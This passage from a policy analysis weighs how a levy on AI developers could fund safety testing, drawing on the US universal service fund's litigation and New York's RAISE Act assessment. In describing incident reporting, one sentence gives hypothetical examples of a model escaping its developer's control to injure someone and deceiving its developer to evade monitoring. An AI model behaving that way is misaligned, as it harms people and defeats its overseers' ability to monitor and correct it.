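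It is also hard to tell what the spending achieves. By April 2024 the FCC had carried out 127 recommendations on the fund from GAO and the inspector general, but 30 remained open. One of the open ones was to rewrite the goals for High Cost so that progress could be measured. An earlier GAO review had found that High Cost also lacked its own regular fraud-risk assessments and a strategy for preventing fraud.

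### What the payers can influence

None of these cases shows capture, in which a carrier gets its way because it pays into the fund. At USAC, capture might mean treating carriers that under-report their revenue leniently, or the board cutting the budget for auditing them.

GAO found that directors answer both to the groups they represent and to USAC, which can create the appearance of a conflict of interest. It reported no case in which this changed a decision. USAC requires directors to disclose their financial interests every year and bars uncompetitive contracts with organisations represented on the board. One director regularly abstains from votes involving an employer that is also a USAC supplier. An FCC official told GAO that no group had outsized influence because the board includes so many interests. GAO compared USAC's ethics policies with the FCC's requirements and interviewed three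 current or former directors, which is enough to show that the safeguards exist but not that they work.

The board's limited powers may protect the fund more than its ethics policy does. Directors can't set the contribution factor or exempt a carrier from paying, so a carrier that wants different rules has more to gain from lobbying the FCC or Congress than the board. Directors can influence USAC's administrative budget, large contracts and executive pay, all of which affect how thoroughly USAC checks people.

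Many carriers also receive money from the fund. A rural phone company can pass its contributions on to customers and keep its High Cost subsidy, so it has more reason to want generous payments than a low levy. Any bias on USAC's board is therefore probably towards spending, which schools and libraries also have reason to favour. A board made up of payers who received nothing back would more likely push to spend less.

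Carriers can also cheat on what they owe. FCC OIG (2024), the inspector general's report to Congress, put the monetary impact of the office's audits and investigations between January and September 2024 at more than $144 million, including an audit of how USAC oversees contributions. A carrier that underpays harms the fund, but it can do so without any influence over USAC.

### The FCC's review

When the FCC made USAC permanent in 1998, it said a review of USAC's performance would be useful, but it never carried out a formal one. In April 2026 it asked the public for ideas about reform. On 16 July it released a draft of a new notice, which Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Opens Review of Universal Service Administration, Questions USAC’s Future* (2026) described as the FCC's first comprehensive review of USAC's operations. The commissioners adopted the notice on 6 August.

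The firm proposals are modest. Directors would have to sign the ethics policy every year, as USAC's employees already do. USAC would publish how long its decisions take, and the rules would state that it may audit schools, libraries and health care providers as well as carriers. USAC could also reclaim money by extrapolating from a sample, so if 8% of a recipient's sampled payments broke the rules, it could demand 8% of everything it had paid that recipient in the audited period. Funds For Learning, a company that works with E-Rate applicants, objects that one school's funding requests can vary too much for this to be fair.

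The FCC only asked for opinions on the larger changes, which include cutting the board from 20 members to 13, filling half the seats with independent experts in areas such as auditing and information security, and abolishing the programme committees. It also asked whether to cap USAC's budget, take over some of its work or replace it. Funds For Learning wants schools and libraries to keep their seats because it thinks E-Rate depends on directors who know what applicants face. A board of accountants would have less of that knowledge, but USAC could get it from an advisory panel with no say over budgets or contracts.

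The telecommunications consultant Doug Dawson defends USAC in POTs and PANs' *Courts Invalidate USAC* (2026), a response to the Fifth Circuit's October ruling against it. He argues that USAC only carries out the FCC's rules, and that the FCC has always been free to audit it or change its rules. He also warns that the FCC doesn't have the staff to take over.

The defence is right about policy and payments, since the FCC writes the rules and certifies every payment. It is less convincing about delays, pay, audits and appeals, where USAC makes many decisions that the FCC never reviews. It also implies that the FCC is responsible for the programmes' worst failures, including the rural auction and the unmeasurable goals. Olivia Trusty, an FCC commissioner, made a similar point in August: "The Commission can delegate work, but it cannot delegate its statutory responsibilities."

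### Spending without a yearly vote

In 1996 Congress gave the fund a permanent, indefinite appropriation, which sets no amount and requires no annual vote. Congress can still order audits, hold hearings and change the law. But unlike an ordinary programme, the fund continues if Congress does nothing, so its critics need a majority to change it.

The FCC and USAC also ran the Affordable Connectivity Program, a broadband discount for poor households, but Congress funded it with $14.2 billion from general revenue and capped USAC's administrative costs at 2%. The discounts ended when the money ran out on 1 June 2024. The universal service fund has no such cap on administrative costs and has never had to stop operating. The FCC can also change what the fund pays for by its own vote. In 2024 it extended E-Rate to Wi-Fi away from school grounds, and in 2025 it reversed that decision.

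Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who requested GAO's 2024 audit, wants to bring the fund into the yearly budget (Communications Daily, *Cruz Hits USAC on 28% 2018-2023 Spending Increase*, 2024). The US Chamber of Commerce and AT&T also favour paying for the programmes from appropriations, which would mean AT&T no longer had to collect the surcharge from its customers.

### Which faults come from the levy

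The payments to dead subscribers and the failed auction were failures in distributing money, and could have happened whatever its source. Taxpayers funded the Affordable Connectivity Program, and in 2023 GAO told the FCC to develop an anti-fraud strategy for it too. A levy that paid for a public testing body's own staff and computing power would avoid most of this risk. Grants for AI safety research would reintroduce some of it, but a few dozen research teams are much easier to check than Lifeline's 7.4 million subscribers.

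The conflicts of interest on the board and the uncertainty about which federal rules apply come from using a private administrator. The FCC chose that arrangement, and a levy doesn't require it. If developers paid a government department directly, they would not need seats on a board, although they could still lobby the department or offer its staff jobs.

Under-reporting is a risk of the levy itself, because USAC relies on carriers to report their own revenue. The lack of a yearly vote comes from the way Congress set up the levy in 1996. Congress could charge AI developers and still decide each year how much of the money a testing body may spend. This would keep spending under regular scrutiny, but the body's income would again depend on each year's budget, which is the problem a levy is supposed to solve.

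## The universal service fund in court

Consumers' Research, an American consumer-education non-profit, has been asking courts to end the universal service levy since late 2021. It lost its main argument in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which six of the nine justices held that Congress may create a levy without fixing its rate. It won on a narrower argument in October 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the FCC had no authority to create USAC because Congress had never specifically given it any.

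### Limits on giving power away

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not pass that power on to anyone else, including the President and federal agencies. But no agency can carry out a law without making some decisions, so courts need a way to tell ordinary discretion from lawmaking. Since *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a case about import duties, the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress laid down an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The law must set out the agency's policy and the limits of its authority clearly enough for a court to tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must give much more guidance when it lets an agency regulate the whole economy than when it lets one define a technical term.

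The Court has found only two laws that failed this test, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum products but gave no criterion for when he should, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for nearly every trade in the country. The Court has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

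A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits the power government can give to private bodies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, including their competitors. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940, so a private body may advise an agency as long as the agency makes the decision.

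### The first challenge

In December 2021 the FCC proposed a contribution factor of 25.2% for the following quarter. Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers asked the FCC to set it at zero. They argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax, and that the FCC had handed that power to USAC, a private company. The FCC did nothing, the rate took effect, and the challengers went to court.

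Consumers' Research brought similar cases in three appeals courts and at first lost all of them. A Fifth Circuit panel rejected the challenge in early 2023, and a Sixth Circuit panel did the same in May, according to Rowings, Chen and Calascione in *Fifth Circuit Rehearing USF Contributions Challenge En Banc*. Both panels found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC controlled USAC. The Eleventh Circuit also rejected the challenge later that year, according to the law firm Wiley in *Fifth Circuit Declares Universal Service Fund Unconstitutional*.

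Meanwhile, the Fifth Circuit had agreed in June 2023 to rehear its own case before the full court (en banc), and on 24 July 2024 it ruled against the fund by nine votes to seven. Communications Daily's *5th Circuit Sides With Consumers' Research in USF Contributions Challenge* (2024) quotes the majority as calling the levy a "misbegotten tax" that USAC set in practice, subject only to the FCC's "rubber stamp".

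The majority doubted that Congress had guided the FCC properly and that the FCC had kept control of USAC, but declined to rule on either point. Instead it held that the two delegations together were unconstitutional even if each was lawful alone. It relied on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court had found that two layers of protection against dismissal together left the President with too little control over an official. The majority also thought that delegating twice made it hard for voters to know whether to blame Congress, the FCC or USAC for the size of the levy.

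The levy continued while the FCC appealed. Government lawyers warned that carriers would demand refunds and try to stop paying, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fifth Circuit Pauses USF Decision While FCC Plans Appeal*. The Fifth Circuit suspended its ruling, and Consumers' Research did not object.

### Why a levy needs no fixed rate

On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit. Consumers' Research had argued that the contributions were taxes, and that any law letting an agency raise a tax must contain a number, such as a rate or a maximum total. Section 254 sets neither a rate nor a maximum total.

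Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that the Court had already refused to make a special rule for taxes, in the 1928 case and again, unanimously, in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989). Such a rule would also threaten the laws that fund bank supervision, which set no numerical limit on what the agencies can charge. The Federal Reserve Board charges the regional Federal Reserve Banks an assessment "sufficient to pay its estimated expenses". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them what it considers necessary or appropriate to do its work.

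A numerical cap does not guarantee a real limit either. Under the rule that Consumers' Research wanted, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, hundreds of times what universal service costs, but could not let it collect only what a tightly defined programme needed without setting a figure.

Kagan therefore applied the ordinary test. Section 254 tells the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" to support universal service, which she read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Similarly, someone asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following the instruction if they ordered 500 pizzas.

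A limit like that depends on what the money has to be sufficient for. Kagan found the answer in the rest of section 254, which names the groups the fund should help and describes the services they should get. The services must be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of households. The FCC may fund different services as technology changes, but only ones that meet these criteria.

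Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, answered that the law tells the FCC only to "consider" the criteria, as the FCC itself had read it for nearly two decades. He also thought the fund's growth showed that nothing limited it. By his count, its payments rose from $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly doubling after inflation. Kagan started from 1999 and found that the fund had grown only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Hers is the fairer comparison, since some programmes were barely running in 1998. But the FCC could have kept spending steady by choice, so her figures don't quite show that the law limits it.

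Gorsuch made a stronger point when he warned that if every criterion is mandatory, as Kagan read the statute, some existing programmes may be illegal. In 2017 the FCC began a multibillion-dollar programme that subsidises, among other things, high-speed services that it admitted most households did not yet have. Kagan's reading saved the levy from one challenge, but the levy's opponents drew on it in their next case, arguing that the FCC had not shown that it was complying with section 254. The FCC (2026), in a brief filed in March, called that claim baseless and said that it was not properly before the court.

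Kagan pointed out that the FCC appoints USAC's board, approves its budget and can overturn any of its decisions on appeal. USAC works out its forecasts under the FCC's rules, and the FCC can change the figures before it sets the rate. The FCC rarely did so, but that didn't matter because nothing took effect without its approval.

She also rejected the idea that two lawful arrangements could add up to an unlawful one here. In the 2010 case, both layers weakened the President's control of an official. The doctrines at issue in the universal service case prevent different wrongs, an agency making law and a private company governing, so a failed claim under one does not strengthen a claim under the other.

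### Is the levy a tax or a fee?

Gorsuch called the contributions a "quintessential tax", a compulsory payment that supports a government programme. He found no case in which the Court had let an agency tax Americans at a rate that Congress had not set, although he accepted that Congress had sometimes capped the total instead. The universal service rate had risen from under 4% to nearly 37% without Congress changing the law.

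Gorsuch therefore had to explain why bank regulators may charge without a fixed rate, and he answered that they collect fees. A fee, as he defined it, pays for a service that the payer receives or a cost that the payer causes, so the agency may collect only enough to cover that service or cost. Banks pay for deposit insurance according to how likely they are to fail. The Agriculture Department's inspection service sets its fee for commercial aircraft by dividing the total cost of inspecting them by the number of aircraft. Universal service contributions have no such link to the carriers that pay them, since the money is spent on schools and rural households.

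Kagan used a narrower definition from *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), under which a fee is a payment for a benefit that the rest of society does not share. Even deposit insurance is hard to classify that way, since it also protects depositors and keeps the banking system stable. Universal service contributions are equally hard to classify, because the public benefits but carriers also gain from a network that reaches everyone, and many receive subsidies from the fund. The carriers' trade associations called the contributions fees, while the government was willing to assume that they were taxes. Kagan did not have to decide which they were, because she read the 1989 decision as making the label irrelevant to how much power Congress can delegate.

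Asking who causes a cost sorts most of these charges quite cleanly, so Kagan probably overstated the difficulty. But Gorsuch had more trouble with the 1989 decision, in which the Court said it need not decide whether a charge on pipeline companies was a fee or a tax. He replied that the pipeline law had a numerical ceiling and would have been upheld either way. That is true, but the Court did not rely on the ceiling when it declined to decide the question.

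Whether a levy is a tax or a fee still matters elsewhere in constitutional law. The federal government may not tax exports, for example, but it can charge exporters a fee for a service. If a levy of this kind is a tax, it must also apply at the same rate throughout the country.

### What the justices left open

In a footnote, the majority declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. The FCC has used them to pay for internet access through E-Rate, which accounted for more than a quarter of the fund's spending in 2025. The criteria that Kagan relied on do not apply to these provisions. Gorsuch pointed out that the challengers could contest them again, and they did.

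Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but said that the case would have been harder if the FCC were an independent agency, one whose leaders the President cannot dismiss at will. He tended to think that the FCC was not independent, because no statute protects its commissioners from dismissal. He worried about Congress giving power to independent agencies because no elected official answers for what they do. He suggested either letting the President dismiss the heads of most such agencies or applying a stricter nondelegation test to them.

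Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who also joined the majority, doubted that the separate rule against delegating to private bodies exists, since nothing in the Constitution's text seems to support it. Her concurrence leaned the opposite way from Kavanaugh's, and neither changed the law. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, says that all three main opinions stress that broader powers need more guidance, and that lower courts may develop this point.

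Gorsuch also listed questions that nobody had argued, including whether the Communications Act allowed the FCC to pass any of its work to a private corporation. *If at First You Don't Succeed*, by lawyers at Wiley, suggests that the dissent may have given the challengers a roadmap.

### The October 2026 ruling

The challengers returned to the Fifth Circuit to contest the 38.1% contribution factor for the last quarter of 2025. One of them, Cause Based Commerce, resells telecommunications services and pays into the fund directly. The challengers raised several constitutional and statutory arguments, and on 15 October 2026 a three-judge panel decided only one of them.

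The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets an agency establish a corporation "to act as an agency" only under a law "specifically authorizing the action". Judge Edith Brown Clement, writing for the panel, concluded that the FCC had created USAC to do government work and that Congress had never specifically authorised it. The FCC had relied on USAC's projections to set the contribution factor, so it had exceeded its powers. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the 38.1% factor and sent the case back to the FCC.

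*Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026) summarises several possible sources of authority that the FCC had offered. The agency cited its general power to do what its other duties require. It also argued that Congress had authorised the National Exchange Carrier Association, USAC's parent, to administer the Lifeline programme, and had later used USAC for two temporary pandemic programmes. The pandemic programmes show that Congress knew about USAC and was content to use it, but giving work to an existing company does not authorise an agency to create it, and the word "specifically" makes it difficult to infer permission from silence.

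The panel's next step looks more vulnerable. According to the Supreme Court, the FCC makes the decision and USAC only advises. Agencies take advice from all sorts of people, and it is not obvious that a rate becomes unlawful because the adviser was created illegally. If this step fails, the rate could survive even if USAC itself is unlawful.

Together, the two rulings leave little room for a private administrator that Congress has not approved. USAC passed the constitutional test in 2025 because the FCC controls it closely. But that control also makes USAC look like a corporation acting as an agency, which the 1945 law forbids without Congress's permission. If the FCC loosened its control to avoid violating that law, it would risk giving public power to a private body.

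The panel did not decide whether the levy itself is lawful, whether anyone is owed a refund, or whether the provisions on advanced services are constitutional. It also left open whether the way USAC's chief executive and directors get their posts violates the Appointments Clause, the constitutional rule on how the government chooses its officers.

The ruling directly affects only one quarter's rate, but Lide and Stokes see no reason its logic would not apply to later quarters. By 21 October, when they wrote, Consumers' Research had challenged every quarterly factor since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision, and the courts had put those cases on hold until the Fifth Circuit ruled. Carriers still have to pay.

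On 30 November the FCC asked all 17 judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, as did consumer groups and NTCA, a trade association for rural broadband companies. Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* that the court's mandate, the order that puts its ruling into effect, was due the following week and that the FCC said it could disrupt the fund immediately. The mandate may come later, because a timely request for rehearing normally delays it until the court decides the request. No separate request for a stay or petition to the Supreme Court was known as of 5 December. The FCC's deadline to petition the Supreme Court does not start running until the Fifth Circuit answers the rehearing request.

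The full court may not be more favourable to the FCC. In 2024 its majority described the FCC's handover to USAC as "unauthorized", although it did not decide the case on that ground. Congress could end the dispute by passing a short law that authorises USAC. The FCC could also produce the projections itself, which might protect the rate but would not settle who may bill carriers and check applications.

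### What a federal AI levy would need

The doctrines in these cases bind Congress and federal agencies, not the states. If Congress required frontier developers to pay for CAISI's testing, these doctrines suggest that the statute should settle the matters below.

| | Universal service law of 1996 | A federal AI levy |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | Every interstate carrier, plus other telecommunications providers that the FCC may add | Developers above stated thresholds for computing power and spending |
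| Purpose | Detailed for most programmes, loose for advanced services to schools, libraries and health care providers | Testing covered models for listed dangers |
| Limit on the amount | Only the word "sufficient" | The cost of that testing, preferably with a maximum rate or total |
| Administrator | None named for the fund as a whole | A named government office, or a corporation that Congress expressly authorises |

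Under the majority's test, the wording of the levy's purpose matters most. A levy sufficient "to promote safe AI" could pay for almost anything, whereas officials can estimate, and a court can check, the cost of testing whether each covered model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Congress could still let the agency add tests as models change, since Kagan accepted that universal service would evolve, but it should provide criteria for adding them. Safety research is harder to limit this way because there is no obvious point at which its funding becomes sufficient, so a fixed sum or a fixed share of the levy would be safer for research grants.

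The 2025 ruling does not require Congress to cap a levy, but a cap would be a simple precaution. Three justices wanted a rate or perhaps a cap, and Gorsuch said he hoped the majority's approach would not last. A cap fixed in dollars could become too low as testing costs rise. The pipeline law in the 1989 case avoided this by limiting the charges to 105% of what Congress appropriated that year. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million, the levy could raise at most $105 million. Gorsuch treated that law as an easy case, but copying it would make the testing body's income depend on Congress's yearly vote again. A maximum rate, such as 0.1% of the payers' revenue, would let the cap rise with that revenue.

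Whether the charge is a fee or a tax depends on what it pays for. Gorsuch counted the Comptroller's assessments on banks as fees because they cover the cost of supervising those banks, and a charge for examining developers' own models would be much the same. But banks need the Comptroller's charter to operate, while developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily. A developer could object that it had neither asked for the service nor caused the cost. A legal duty to submit models for testing would weaken that objection and make the charge look more like a fee. A charge that funded grants to university researchers or studies of Chinese models would look like a tax, at least to the dissenters. Congress could pay for that work from general revenue, or set the tax rate itself.

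CAISI could not start charging developers on its own initiative. In the 1974 cable television case, the Court interpreted a general law on agency fees to allow charges based only on the "value to the recipient". Kavanaugh noted in 2025 that courts presume Congress has not delegated major decisions unless it clearly says so. A levy that also paid for research would need its own statute.

Placing the levy in a government department would avoid the dispute over USAC's role. Developers could still advise on the budget, but if the largest ones could as a group set what their smaller rivals paid, the law would resemble the coal law that the Court struck down in 1936. Deciding how independent the office should be is harder. CAISI's troubles in 2026 came partly from its dependence on the administration. An independent agency is the obvious remedy, but Kavanaugh's concurrence makes it riskier. He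 proposed letting the President dismiss the leaders of such agencies or requiring Congress to give them much more detailed instructions, and either change would weaken the case for an independent agency.

Congress should also expect to be sued over an AI levy, by better-funded opponents than the universal service levy faced. In 2025 the carriers' trade associations defended that levy, because many carriers get money back from the fund and all of them can pass the cost on to customers. The challengers were a non-profit, a small carrier and some consumers. AI developers would get no subsidies in return, so the largest payers might sue.

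Developers would also have regular opportunities to challenge an AI levy. The Supreme Court let Consumers' Research challenge a rate that had expired years earlier, because a three-month rate ends before any court can finish reviewing it. Opponents can therefore challenge each new rate. If the agency reset an AI levy once a year, developers would have one new rate to challenge each year, instead of the four that the FCC sets.

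## New York's assessment on large frontier developers

New York has passed a levy on AI developers, though Congress has not. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest frontier developers to pay the running costs of the office that supervises them. The charge is divided pro rata and has no cap. It covers supervision, and using it to test models would require a strained reading of the Act.

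Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten Act on 27 March 2026. It closely follows California's frontier AI law but adds the assessment, which was not in California's law or in earlier versions of the New York bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

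### Who has to pay

The rewritten Act, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It counts as a "large frontier developer" and must pay the assessment if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business in any country counts, so an AI laboratory that sells nothing can qualify if a search or social media company owns it.

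Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports about their models and tell the state about serious incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office has to handle those reports, but the large developers pay for all of its work, so new entrants avoid a cost that their bigger competitors cover.

The revenue test leaves out a company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue so far. The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill introduced in late October 2026, would close that gap by covering frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

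The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer could avoid the charge by staying out of the state, but it would lose customers worth far more than any likely charge. Universities doing academic research are exempt, as is Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium.

Before operating in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share. The statement lists its offices, main owners and contact people, and the developer must renew it every two years. If a developer fails to pay on time, the office may hold a hearing and then order it to pay an amount equal to what it owes. Failing to file, or leaving false information uncorrected, costs $1,000 a day. Those sums would be small for a company with $500 million in revenue. The stronger sanction is that a developer cannot legally operate a frontier model in the state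 if it hasn't paid.

### What the money can pay for

The assessment covers "the operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs, of administering the obligations" in the Act. Direct costs would include the salaries of the people who read the reports. The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, so indirect costs would presumably include a share of the department's rent, computer systems and senior management.

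The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) registers large developers, publishes a list of them and collects reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 72 hours. For example, a model might escape its developer's control and injure someone, or deceive its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless it agrees to another schedule. The office may write rules requiring further reports. From 2028 it will publish a yearly report on what it has learned.

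The assessment appears to cover the cost of obligations under the whole Act, because the clause refers to obligations imposed by "this article", which is the entire Act. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes it more narrowly, as covering the cost of the disclosure obligations, which would make it a small registration fee. The clause's place in the section on disclosure statements gives that reading some support.

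It is less clear whether developers must also pay for enforcement in court, because the clause does not specify whose operating expenses it covers. The attorney general, Letitia James, can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November she announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. If the department tried to bill developers for this unit, it would have to separate the unit's work on the Act from its work on other laws, and developers could argue that suing them does not count as "administering" the Act.

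Model testing is hard to justify under the clause because the Act doesn't require developers to give the office access to their models or tell the office to test them. Large developers must explain how they use outside evaluators and disclose the extent of those evaluators' involvement. The original bill also required them to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement. The office might still justify buying access to a released model, as any customer can, to test whether the developer had misled the public about its risks. Such tests would be a modest enforcement expense and far more limited than the long tests of unreleased models that AISI and CAISI run. The clause would not cover grants for safety research.

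New York plans to test AI systems through a different body. In November Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will be at Binghamton University and use Empire AI's computing power, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that its researchers will study whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results. Nothing in the Act lets the assessment on developers pay for the centre. The legislature could change this by adding the centre's tests of covered models to the costs that the assessment covers.

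RAISE Act 2.0 would bring the office closer to testing. State-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, and DIGIT could limit the computing power developers use for training if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. If legislators put these duties in the same article, the assessment would automatically cover the cost of licensing examiners. It might also cover the examiners' own fees, depending on who hired them.

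### How the department bills other industries

The Department of Financial Services already recovers its costs from the firms it supervises. Under section 206 of the state's Financial Services Law, it charges banks and insurers for the cost of regulating their respective industries. It estimates the year's costs and collects the money in quarterly instalments. Once it knows what it spent, it sends each firm a final bill or a credit.

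The way the bill is divided depends on the industry. The law requires insurers based in New York to pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. For banks and virtual currency firms, the superintendent, who heads the department, decides the division, which must be just and reasonable. The department's rules for these firms broadly base each firm's share on the time supervisors spend on it and the size of its business.

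Virtual currency is the closest precedent for AI, because it was also a new industry with at most a few dozen firms. The department began licensing those firms in 2015, but the legislature did not let it bill them for their supervision until 2022. The department then took about another year to adopt a rule for dividing the cost. AI developers, by contrast, will owe their share from the day the Act takes effect.

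### Dividing the bill among five developers

The Act requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. By early December 2026 the department did not appear to have published a rule for dividing the cost, a budget for the office or an estimate of developers' bills, although its registration portal had been open since 10 November.

The missing rule greatly affects how much each developer pays. The table below uses an invented example in which the office costs $6 million a year and five large developers register. It splits the cost in three ways: equally, by worldwide revenue (the measure the Act uses to decide who is large), and by supervisors' time. The last column is based on developers A to E taking up 20%, 15%, 30%, 25% and 10% of the supervisors' hours.

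| Developer | Worldwide revenue | Equal shares | Split by revenue | Split by supervisors' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | $1.2 million | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| B | $160 billion | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $0.9 million |
| C | $25 billion | $1.2 million | $250,000 | $1.8 million |
| D | $14 billion | $1.2 million | $140,000 | $1.5 million |
| E | $1 billion | $1.2 million | $10,000 | $0.6 million |

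If the department chose revenue and followed its usual billing method, A would pay $1 million a quarter. If the office then spent $6.6 million instead of $6 million, A's share would rise to $4.4 million and it would owe another $400,000 at the end of the year.

Splitting by revenue charges almost the whole bill to conglomerates that earn most of their money from something other than AI. C and D might be specialist laboratories whose models create most of the office's work, yet together they would pay less than 7% of its costs. Splitting by time matches charges to the work much better, but it makes payments less predictable and gives developers a small reason to report less. A mixture of the two, as for banks, seems the most likely choice.

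With so few developers paying, the loss of one would quickly raise the others' bills. If A left the market and the office still cost $6 million, B's bill would triple to $4.8 million under the revenue rule but rise only to $1.5 million under equal shares. The office's income would be safe under either rule, as under any assessment, and for now the sums are too small for rising bills to matter much.

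### Limits on the bill and on the payers' influence

The Act sets no maximum, in dollars or as a share of revenue, but state law may limit the assessment. In *Jewish Reconstructionist Synagogue v. Roslyn Harbor* (1976), New York's highest court struck down a village rule that made zoning applicants pay whatever their cases cost the village, because the rule did not limit charges to necessary expenses. The case is a weaker precedent against the department, because the legislature expressly authorised the AI assessment, while the village had only an implied power to charge. Still, it suggests that a developer could challenge a bill that includes costs unrelated to the Act. The legislature also votes each year on what the department may spend, a check that the universal service fund lacks.

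Developers have no seat on any board that runs the office, so they cannot steer it the way a payer might steer a body like USAC. They could still influence it informally, because the office is small and depends on them for nearly all its information. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the office's first full-time hire was its deputy director, Marc Gilman. He had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Outsiders will struggle to judge whether the office is too lenient, because the Act exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's freedom of information law.

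The attorney general, who sues developers over safety failures, is a partial safeguard because she works outside the department that bills them. But her unit will often need information from the office, and the Act only requires the office to consider sending her the reports.

No developer seems to have objected publicly to the assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic told The New York Times in December 2025 that they supported the Act, while asking for a federal law. The Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, boasted in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) of winning despite millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies. The assessment can't have been the main target of that lobbying, because earlier versions of the bill didn't include it. The amounts developers owe are also likely to be tiny compared with their revenue. In the example above, the office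 costs a thousandth of 1% of the five companies' combined revenue.

California imposes nearly the same duties without charging developers a fee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that both states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois will instead require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, which means much of the money spent on checking them will go to private auditors.

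### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. A few days before Hochul signed the first version of the Act, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, as the National Law Review notes. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states whose AI laws conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the department considers onerous.

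An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that New York's Act conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Describing the administration's position, a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

Congress is the more serious threat. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would also expand CAISI, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Their bill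 would leave states a smaller role, in which a state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and help enforce the federal penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

Federal preemption could end the assessment even if the law did not mention it, because developers pay only the cost of administering the Act's obligations. If Congress suspended those obligations, the office would have almost nothing left to bill for. A general tax on AI revenue would not have this weakness because it would not depend on those obligations. If a federal standard for reporting incidents were at least as strict as New York's, the Act would allow the office to let developers follow the federal standard and send the office copies of their reports, but they would still owe the assessment.

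### Interstate commerce

The executive order also directs the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. Developers could argue that New York is in effect regulating models trained in California or Texas and sold everywhere.

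That argument became much weaker after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. Under that ruling, a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. New York's Act treats developers the same wherever they are based, so a claim that it discriminates against out-of-state developers would be hard to make.

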